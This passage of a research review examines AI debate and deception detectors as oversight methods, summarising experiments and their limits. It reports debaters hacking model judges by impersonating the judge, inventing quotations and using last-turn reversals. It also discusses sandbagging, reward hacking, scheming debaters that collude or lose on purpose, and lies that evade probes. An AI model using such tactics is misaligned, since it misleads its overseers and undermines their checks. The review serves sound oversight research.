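Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a debater can learn which claims the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge misjudges 2% of simple claims. If the mistakes are random and each debate ends with the judge ruling on one simple claim, the judge gets about 2% of debates wrong. Now suppose the judge always misjudges the same claims, and an argument contains 100 simple claims. If each independently has a 2% chance of being one the judge gets wrong, the argument has an 87% chance of containing at least one. A dishonest debater who knows which claim it is can steer the debate towards it.

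In the insurance example, the owner might wrongly believe a password and encryption are the same thing. A debater who knew this would try to make the case depend on whether the laptop had a password. The opponent could explain the difference, but the owner might not believe the explanation. Narrowing a debate to one point makes the judge's task easier, but it also lets a single mistake decide the outcome.

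If the protocol instead chose the final point at random, a liar could not influence the choice, but an honest debater also could not direct the judge to the one false step among 100.

### Reducing the judge's errors

Some biases are easy to counter once researchers know about them. Khan and colleagues showed each debate to the model judge twice, with the two sides in opposite order, to reduce the effect of an answer's position. Having both sides write at the same time also helps. When Carro and colleagues' debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing, perhaps because nobody could reply to the last argument. Word limits reduce the advantage of length. These measures don't address unknown biases, which a debater could learn to find through training.

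Developers can also improve the judge. Khan and colleagues found that showing GPT-4 Turbo a few earlier debates with the correct verdicts raised its accuracy by about six percentage points. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 debates between people also helped when it learned only the correct verdicts, but it became less accurate when it also learned to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Both methods need debates with known answers, which will be scarce for the questions people most need help with.

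Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from courts and debating competitions, such as a checklist that could make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. On the necklace story, the figures were 85% and 25%.

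Liu and colleagues did not test a checklist, and telling judges to focus on physical evidence might not produce the same improvement. On the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% against 76%), and two of the four stories gave judges little of it to use. Judges who cited physical evidence also sided with the manipulated argument about as often as the rest.

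Another option is to discard verdicts that judges are unsure about. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who read debates without asking questions were right 94% of the time when their confidence was at least 75%, and those verdicts covered 65% of the questions. But Liu and colleagues' most confident participants were right less than half the time. Confidence seems useful when the debate gives judges real evidence, but if they are close to guessing, discarding the unsure verdicts could leave a developer with confident mistakes.

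Juries might also help, since different people may have different weaknesses. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) discusses group verdicts. It belongs to a literature that, according to Liu and colleagues, covers both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries. In the 2026 experiment with 507 people, the best human results came from votes, but a vote helps only if most judges lean towards the truth.

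Suppose each of 101 jurors independently has a 55% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. If a rhetorical trick lowers each juror's chance by nine percentage points to 46%, roughly the shift that Liu and colleagues measured, the majority is right only 21% of the time. Majority voting can therefore magnify a modest bias. But if the jurors start at 65% and fall to 56%, the majority is still right about 89% of the time.

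Khan and colleagues asked a model judge for several verdicts on the same case and took the majority. Voting raised accuracy by four percentage points in debates, where the judge was usually right. It lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point in consultancy, where the judge did only slightly better than chance. A panel of people with different backgrounds, or of models from different developers, would help if a trick that works on some members fails on the others, but it would help much less against a trick that works on nearly everyone.

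## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

Khan and colleagues strengthened their debaters by choosing the best of several drafts. Training changes a debater far more, because it alters the model itself and strengthens whatever wins verdicts over thousands of attempts. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model has many chances to find them. Debate is supposed to help because the opponent has a reason to warn the judge when the model exploits one.

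### Training against a judge with no opponent

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training from human feedback can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a similar effect with a model as the judge. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training made the model more likely to give the answers it had accepted and less likely to give those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers on 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

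Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by not letting the model reason before it answered. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is wrong 80% of the time has many chances to fool its judge. When the model could reason, it was right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was only about 0.1. The larger gap was therefore measured on a model working at the limit of its ability.

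Judges that were not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often after it. A Llama model accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. In one run, 55% of the wrong answers convinced all three judges, including the one used in training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of favourable verdicts, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly, so the judge's verdicts caused the problem rather than the training method.

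When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. In a test on programming problems, the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, became easier to fool when it had to answer first. This remedy is unlikely to help with scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks that the judge can't solve.

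### The first gain from training debaters

Radhakrishnan tried training debaters in 2023, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first positive result. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on people's verdicts in earlier debates.

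The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, and then debated copies of itself. At each of its turns it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end. Training then aimed for the model to prefer the first speech over the second with probability

P(first preferred) = σ(7 × (r₁ − r₂))

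where σ is the function that probes use to turn a total into a score between 0 and 1. If one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other left it 50% confident, the target was σ(1.4), or about 80%.

This stage of training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 hard questions, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the debaters had trained without being told which answers were right. Similar training for consultants raised how often the judge sided with them from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

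Training nearly doubled the number of words that debaters quoted from the story. Consultants quoted less after training and mostly repeated the same passages in their second speech. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been the judge in training. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned partly what worked on the training judge in particular.

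Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts, so the opponent's replies contributed little. The experiment also improved the judge's verdicts rather than the model's answers. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so half of the training rewarded it for defending a wrong answer well. Two experiments in 2026 instead let the model propose its own answer, so they could test whether training on debates makes a model answer correctly more often.

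### Debate training on mathematics problems

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The same model played both the proposer, which solved the problem, and the critic, which attacked the solution. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged. Alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

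Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution. In a third condition, a program rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, which gave a rough upper limit on what training could achieve. In the other two conditions, they used the known answers only to measure the results.

The researchers were looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is assigned. They measured it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which shows how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

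MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. The table uses invented figures for 100 answers, 70 of them correct, to show why MCC is useful.

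| Stage of training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's win rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 0.61 |
| After the proposer learns to fool the judge | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 95% | 0.15 |
| After the critic learns to fool the judge | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 22% | 0.24 |

The MCC falls when either side exploits the judge, whereas the win rate rises or falls depending on which side does. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

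In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while the MCC and then accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained close to its peak. The peaks were 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with known answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. The gain itself is only about two percentage points. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The 45% is also uncertain, since the upper limit comes from a single run. If that limit were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap.

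The stability after the peak matters more in practice. A developer who has no known answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy later declines may leave them with a worse model than they could have had. However, some of the stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A baseline run at the same reduced rate would show how much the critic contributed.

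### What the proposer and the critic learned

The baseline proposer learned crude ways to influence the judge. It inserted comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic, such as "The judge is convinced". About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

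These tricks spread easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the model that learned from known answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap was smaller for the baseline's reward from the judge. They attribute this to a judge tending to make the same mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If they are right, even a small number of tasks with an exploitable judge could teach a model tricks that it uses elsewhere.

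In debates, the proposer did not show these behaviours late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

The researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. A second version of the instructions, which asked for the strongest case against every solution, led to the same behaviour. The reward, which gave the critic nothing for conceding, affected its behaviour more than the instructions did.

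This behaviour does not mean the model couldn't recognise a correct solution. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn which true arguments work. This limits debate as a training method, because an honest critic has to persuade the judge as well as find the error.

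The critic needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The main runs allowed 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for going over. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. A drawback of the word limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

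### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems without help. The proposer in the baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With all three turns, accuracy nearly matched what debate had achieved with the stronger judge. The reply had shown no benefit in preliminary tests with the stronger judge.

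The arguments, however, were worse. The critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters. The proposer answered with similar emphasis and accusations of its own. Yet when the debate included the proposer's reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the proposer's original solutions improved. A developer who plans to use only those solutions might accept such arguments, but the debates would be a poor guide for a person who had to read them.

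Other ways of helping the judge did not work as well. When the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Requiring the proposer to set out its solution in short numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### When the critic wins too often

In a concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues got a more troubling result. They trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in a collection of competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They expected training on known answers to work best and training a proposer without a critic to work worst. Accuracy rose in every condition, and debate ranked between these two.

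However, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, especially in the version where the critic spoke twice. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and then declare the solution wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same trend appeared more gradually when Qwen3-30B itself was the judge. These results come from a single random seed, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

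The proposer kept improving even as the judge got worse. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, points out that the judge only has to be informative on average. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The proposer loses most of its debates, but a correct solution still gets five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training compares solutions to the same problem and reinforces the better-rewarded ones, so it can still favour correct answers. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

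| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Largely within the model's ability from the start |
| Proposer's reasoning | No deliberate handicap | Limited to 768 tokens |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Accuracy | Above the baseline, below training on known answers | The same order with the weaker judge |
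| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than in the baseline | Fell as the critic improved |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first two differences. A model that already solves most of the problems has little mathematics left to learn, so training may mainly reward it for becoming more persuasive. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues had to restrict their model's reasoning, which made the task less realistic.

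The limit on critiques probably explains more of the difference. When Kenton and colleagues removed it, their critic also dominated the debates, even though the problems were still hard for the model. The critic spoke last in the main debates of both experiments, so speaking last cannot fully explain the difference. The judge's strength probably also matters, since the critic started inventing quotations when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. No experiment has varied all these features separately.

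### Does the critic need to be trained?

A fixed critic would be much simpler to use than a trained one, and it could not learn to exploit the judge. To test whether it would work as well, Arcadia Alignment selected among many arguments instead of training the models. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored every exchange.

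The researchers could make either side stronger by choosing the best of n arguments. If N arguments are ranked by score, with rank N the highest, the argument at rank k wins a random draw of n (with repeats allowed) with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being drawn in one draw and an 18% chance in ten. The critic chooses critiques the same way, except that it prefers those that leave the proposer with the lowest score.

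On programming problems, choosing solutions more selectively without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this effect on both programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. Adding a reply to the critic further improved accuracy on the programming problems and on a set of visual puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. Choosing the critic's strongest critiques made no clear difference on average. The researchers call this result inconclusive. Their estimates became noisier as they chose more selectively from a limited pool of critiques, so they could have missed a small benefit.

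Stronger critiques did help on some programming problems by giving a counterexample. One program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching structure. For a centre point connected to two others, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and concluded that the formula was correct in this case. A stronger critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge rejected the program with near certainty.

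The formula is wrong, but so is the critic's number. The correct number is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first branch, one to return to the centre and an average of three more to reach the second branch. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false statement that it evidently did not check. A reward based on verdicts would reinforce this kind of critique as much as a correct one.

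Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. This preliminary result suggests the opposite of Arcadia Alignment's experiment, but both could be true. A fixed critic may be good enough while the proposer is only choosing among solutions it can already write, but longer training could teach the proposer to write solutions whose errors that critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may start to help only then.

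### From correct answers to honest ones

All of these results depend on tasks with answers that researchers can check, which they need to measure success. But mathematics may be unusually favourable to debate, because a critic can often point to a specific false step. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when the question involves a value judgement or has no clear answer.

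In another respect, their set-up was harder than it needed to be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so even when the critic exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer happened to be right. A debate about whether that step was sound could have been easier to judge and would have been closer to the original idea of narrowing a dispute to one point.

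A model can also become more accurate without becoming more honest. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. Kenton and colleagues did not measure what their model believed, and they left the effect of debate training on deception to future work. Debate training could make the login-page model better at writing safe code, but the model could still give a false assurance whenever it expected the critic to miss the flaw.

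In the experiment that came closest to testing dishonesty, the proposer was told to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers won more often. But this also happened in the baseline without a critic, so the reward alone was enough to change the behaviour. A prompt is also easier to overcome than deception that a model has learned in training.

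The critic's behaviour is concerning because inventing a quotation from a solution it has just read is hard to explain as an honest mistake. The proposer and the critic were the same model with different instructions, so the model that learned to solve problems more accurately also learned to bluff when playing the critic. Irving and colleagues proposed skipping the debate after training and using the proposer's opening answer. It is not known whether the critic's habits would affect those answers. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but need twice the memory.

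These protocols also lack the theoretical protection against obfuscated arguments that prover-estimator debate offers. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with that protocol on questions about long texts. They report that the models settled on uninformative strategies or exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training. However, their models had only one billion parameters and sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The experiment shows that the protocol does not work automatically, but it is weak evidence about how a more capable model would learn to play it.

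Finally, the judges in all of these debate experiments were language models. The judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was trained on human verdicts, but no person judged the trained debaters. The experiments therefore don't show how people respond to a trained debater. This is an important gap in the evidence because Liu and colleagues' participants were vulnerable to rhetorical techniques that nobody had trained a model to use.

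People could not judge every debate used in training. Wells and colleagues used 51,200 debates over 100 training steps, and judging them at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. Developers would have to train a model on a smaller number of human verdicts and use it as the judge, as Irving and colleagues proposed. The debaters could then exploit the model's own mistakes as well as those it had learned from people. Regular checks by people who had not supplied the training verdicts could reveal this, provided they could judge the debates correctly.

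## Which falsehoods does each method catch, and can the two be combined?

Training can teach a model to exploit the mistakes of a detector or a judge. These mistakes differ because a detector looks for signs that the model is being deceptive, while a debate tests whether its claim is true.

| | Deception detector | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether the model believes its statement or means to mislead | Whether the claim is true |
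| Labels | Honest and deceptive examples, for training and testing | Questions with known answers, mainly for testing |
| Access to the model's internals | Necessary for a probe but not for a text monitor | None |
| Cost per answer | Very low for a probe; at least one model call for a text monitor | Several model calls and the judge's time |
| What breaks under training pressure | The model learns to tell lies that the detector misses | The debaters learn arguments that exploit the judge |

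According to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a probe can work with very few examples of the behaviour it is trained to detect. Researchers would then need fewer labels, but they would still need reliably labelled examples of deception, and one wrong label matters more among ten examples than among thousands.

A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model already produces. A debate in Khan and colleagues' format requires six arguments of up to 150 words each, which someone then has to read and assess.

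Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives a reason to expect probes to hold up better under training than methods that judge only behaviour. A model may have little control over what it represents as true, and it may need that representation to deceive. This protection is limited, since Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell lies that a probe missed. Debate relies instead on an opponent that can adapt as the proposer finds new tricks, although the opponent may find some too.

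### Five kinds of falsehood

Debate's clearest advantage is catching honest errors, such as an overlooked flaw in the login page, which even a perfect deception probe would not flag. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes detected a "liar" model in 96% to 100% of cases but missed a "fanatic" that behaved the same way. Debate can also miss honest errors if the critic shares the proposer's blind spots.

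Some text monitors do catch honest errors. EleutherAI, an AI research group, built one for a lie-detection contest in July 2026. A small model answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, and separately rewrote that reply as a list of factual claims. It then used its own knowledge to judge whether the reply was deceptive, under instructions to count any confident false claim as deception. EleutherAI acknowledges that people may question how far this counts as lie detection. It is also unsure how well such a judge would work on a model that knows more than the judge, which is the situation debate is meant for.

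If the model knows about the flaw and denies it, both methods have a good chance of catching the lie. The critic can quote the faulty line, and the probe can pick up the conflict between the denial and what the model believes about the code. On politically motivated falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.98. The debate could still fail if the owner doesn't understand the critic's explanation, and the probe could fail if the lie is unlike those it was trained on. Because these failures have different causes, it is worth using both methods.

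Misleading truths are harder for a detector to catch. Berger takes an example from Bronston v. United States. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had personal accounts in Switzerland. Berger wrote a lie, a misleading truth and an honest answer for each of 97 questions, ran them through three models, and tested probes trained to separate true statements from false ones.

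| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions with answers | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Questions with answers | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Questions with answers | 80% | 64% | 5% |

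All three probes did better when given the question, but they may have been detecting irrelevance rather than deception. When the question is what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the misleading reply describes the prey of African predators, and a probe could flag it because it doesn't answer the question. The models are also small, and Berger supplied the replies, so the experiment does not show how well probes would detect true but misleading replies that a capable model writes itself.

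In a debate, an opponent could point out that Bronston had answered for his company and not for himself. That would be enough if the judge had to decide whether he had answered the question. But the opponent would need evidence to prove that he had personal accounts. In most debate experiments, judges choose which of two answers is correct, so there is little direct evidence on how they handle statements that are true but misleading.

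Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, may not involve any false statement. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models trained to perform at full strength only when the prompt contained a password. Probes indicated that one of them, Cedar, had internal representations of deception and sandbagging. Methods that read activations worked better on an earlier model, which probably had a clearer internal representation of itself as sandbagging. The researchers warn that a real sandbagging model might have no such representation, which would leave a probe with less to detect. Among Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight models with something to hide, the lowest score was also for one that underperforms, in its case on mathematics.

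A critic can show that a sandbagging model's answer is wrong, and the judge can reject it. But the judge would also reject the answer if the model were unable to solve the problem. If the model writes a program that is correct but slow, the critic has nothing to refute unless the judge is asked whether a better program exists. The critic could then win by writing one, provided it is not sandbagging too.

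The last case is a claim that nobody can check, such as a prediction that no attacker will break into the login page in the next five years. A debate judge can check some of the supporting arguments but not the prediction itself. Shah and colleagues explain that if the argument is obfuscated, the opponent can only guess which step is false. The judge should then decline to decide.

A detector could still be useful here because it can be used without knowing whether the claim is true. If the model expects a break-in but promises there won't be one, a probe might pick up the conflict, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did when a model denied hidden goals and no reader could have recognised the denials as false. If the probe finds nothing, the owner learns at most that the model is sincere. The model may still be wrong about the next five years, or have no settled view.

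### Why debate cannot show that a model is scheming

A model is scheming if it secretly pursues a goal its developers would reject while appearing to cooperate. Debate needs no labels of intent because the judge only has to decide whether the code is safe. A model that lied about the code and a model that misread it should both lose, so the developer cannot tell from the verdict whether the model lied or made a mistake.

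Winning a debate does not show that a model has no hidden objective either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines debaters that follow the rules and argue honestly but have a hidden objective, and finds that they may still disclose information they should not through the transcript. For instance, a debater could correctly argue that a login page is unsafe but choose examples that teach an accomplice reading the transcript how to break in.

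Developers could hold a debate about whether a model is scheming, with one side arguing that it has a hidden goal and the other offering an innocent explanation for its behavior. The judge would need evidence that distinguishes between these explanations, such as whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. To measure how often judges reach the right answer, researchers would need models that they know to be scheming, which are also in short supply for research on detectors.

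### Why the published accuracies cannot be compared

No published study appears to have run debates and a deception detector on the same answers. The contest that EleutherAI entered comes closest, scoring text monitors and detectors with access to activations on the same models and questions, but no opponent challenged the suspect model's answers. *Caught in the Act* (2025) compares probes on six models with GPT-4o, which reads arguments and rates them for deception, also without an opponent.

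Even within the contest, scores depended heavily on the test data. The organisers' own text monitor had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one set of transcripts and 0.56, close to guessing, on the other. Their three probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64 over both sets. EleutherAI's text monitor reached 0.926, and adding information from the suspect model's internals raised this to 0.945. EleutherAI had spent a month adjusting its methods to these two sets, so its scores on new data may be lower. Because a detector's score can vary this much with the data, comparing a debate result from one experiment with a detector result from another cannot show which method is better.

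The two methods are also scored differently. A judge accuracy of 88% and an AUROC of 0.88 both mean that, given one true answer and one false one, the method can tell which is which 88% of the time. But the judge in a typical debate compares two answers to the same question, whereas AUROC usually compares answers to different questions. Neither number measures the share of honest answers the method would reject if it assessed them one at a time.

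Honest errors cause a deeper problem because a perfect detector would label them honest and a perfect debate would label them false, so any single answer key would mark one of the two methods wrong. A fair comparison would label each answer for both whether it is true and whether the model believes it, and report the results for each combination. Researchers could also compare the incentives each method creates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their agent score difference to work for many oversight methods, and it could be applied to a detector by treating the detector's honesty score as the judge's verdict.

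### Debating only what the detector flags

A detector that needs little compute could select which answers to debate. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, and that the detector flags 57 of the lies and 198 of the honest answers. These match the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for false claims at their 2% threshold. Suppose also that every false answer is a lie, and that a debate judge is right 80% of the time, whether the answer is true or false.

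If every answer goes to a debate, the judge catches 80 lies and rejects 1,980 of the 9,900 honest answers (20%). If only the 255 flagged answers go to a debate, the judge catches about 45 lies and rejects about 40 honest answers. The last row of the table uses a looser threshold, at which the detector flags 5% of honest answers and all the lies, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' small sample of 37 runs.

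| Procedure | Debates | Lies caught | Honest answers rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| Debate on every answer | 10,000 | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Debate on flagged answers | 255 | about 45 | about 40 | 53% |
| Debate on flagged answers, looser threshold | 595 | 80 | 99 | 45% |

If a person needs ten minutes to judge a debate, judging all 10,000 takes about 1,700 hours and judging 255 takes about 43. Judging the answers flagged at the looser threshold takes about 100 hours and, in this example, catches as many lies as debating everything. A developer who plans to debate the flagged answers can therefore accept a detector that raises more false alarms.

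The calculation assumes independence: the judge is right 80% of the time whether or not the detector flagged the answer. But an honest answer that sounds evasive might mislead both. At the 2% threshold, the debates could correct anywhere from none to all of the detector's 198 false alarms, depending on how many are among the 1,980 honest answers that the judge would reject. The number of lies caught could be anywhere from 37 to 57, depending on how many of the judge's 20 missed lies are among those the detector flagged. Telling the judge that the detector flagged an answer could also break independence by making the judge suspicious, so it would be better not to.

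The assumption that every false answer is a lie matters even more. Suppose 300 of the 9,900 sincere answers are honest errors. The detector would flag about six of them at the 2% threshold, and debating those six would catch about five. Debating every answer would catch about 240. A developer who debates only the answers a lie detector flags would therefore miss most of the honest errors that debate could catch, unless they also debate a random sample of the answers the detector didn't flag.

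### Designs that choose what to debate

SOLiD already sends answers flagged by a lie detector to an expensive reviewer. In principle, a debate could replace that reviewer or help a less qualified one.

*SFGA* (2026) describes a similar design for deciding whether to buy a set of training data. Statistical tests settle the clear cases. If the results are borderline or conflict, one model argues for buying and another argues against it. Each replies once to the other, and a third model makes a recommendation. The debate is then repeated with the speaking order reversed, and a changed recommendation indicates that the order mattered more than the evidence. A lie detector could likewise send only statements with middling scores to a debate, rather than those with the most suspicious scores.

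Any such filter has to pick the cases where debate would improve the result. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested a low-compute filter on 127 questions to which a small Llama model had given unanimous answers. Debate helped on 17 of them. The researchers challenged the model's answer once on every question to see whether its reaction would identify those 17. The model changed its answer every time, so its reaction did not distinguish them from the rest. This was a single small model, and a probe's score is a different kind of signal, but a developer could test a probe in the same way before relying on it to choose which cases to debate.

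### Letting debaters cite a model's internals

Interpretability tools such as probes help people work out what is happening inside a model. If the debaters could use them, Bob could show the judge that when Alice says the code is safe, her activations resemble those of a lying model. This would be most valuable for claims that nobody can check directly. Alice could reply that the probe often raises false alarms, so the judge would have to know how reliable it is. The judge should get the reading directly from the tool, not from Bob, because the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained sometimes invented quotations.

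In the comments on *AGI safety career advice*, one participant thought it fairly plausible that developers could train an AI to use such tools to show that another AI is deceptive. Another objected that access to a model's weights and activations may let debaters expose deception, but "that alone gets you nothing" unless they also have a reliable incentive to do it. This participant saw getting the debaters to do their best to expose deception, and not to cooperate with each other, as essentially the whole problem.

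Debate's zero-sum reward is supposed to give Bob an incentive to expose Alice's falsehoods, but it works only if Bob is trying to win. Engels and colleagues assume in their experiments that both debaters will argue against each other in earnest, and they list this assumption as a limitation. If Alice and Bob are copies of a model with a hidden goal, Bob may lose on purpose to protect that goal. Training could correct this only if Bob sometimes exposed Alice and was rewarded for it.

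The objector also doubts that anyone can define deception precisely enough. Debaters would learn to find whatever fits the definition used in training and miss other kinds of deception. The reply in the discussion is that debate only has to work until AI systems can help align their successors, not for arbitrarily capable models. The objector accepts that this might happen, but sees no principled way to tell in advance when debate would stop being safe. The disagreement is therefore more about whether developers would know when to stop trusting these tools than about whether the tools would ever catch a deceptive model.

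Buhl and colleagues suggest a looser combination, in which a safety case includes separate arguments based on debate and on a model's internals. The case might then hold up even if each argument has flaws. The developers examine the internals themselves, so no debater has to volunteer anything.

Developers can also test the model on an answer they have written for it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* proposes following up by asking the model whether it believed its answer, filling in "yes" as the reply, and running a lie detector on that "yes". It is an open question whether detectors are reliable on words the model did not choose, although Hollinsworth and colleagues had some success with inserted answers when they monitored agents.

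A developer could ask both debaters the same question at the end of a debate. This would make sense only if the debaters chose their own sides. If the protocol assigns the sides, one debater often has to defend an answer it does not believe, and the detector would flag it for following the rules.
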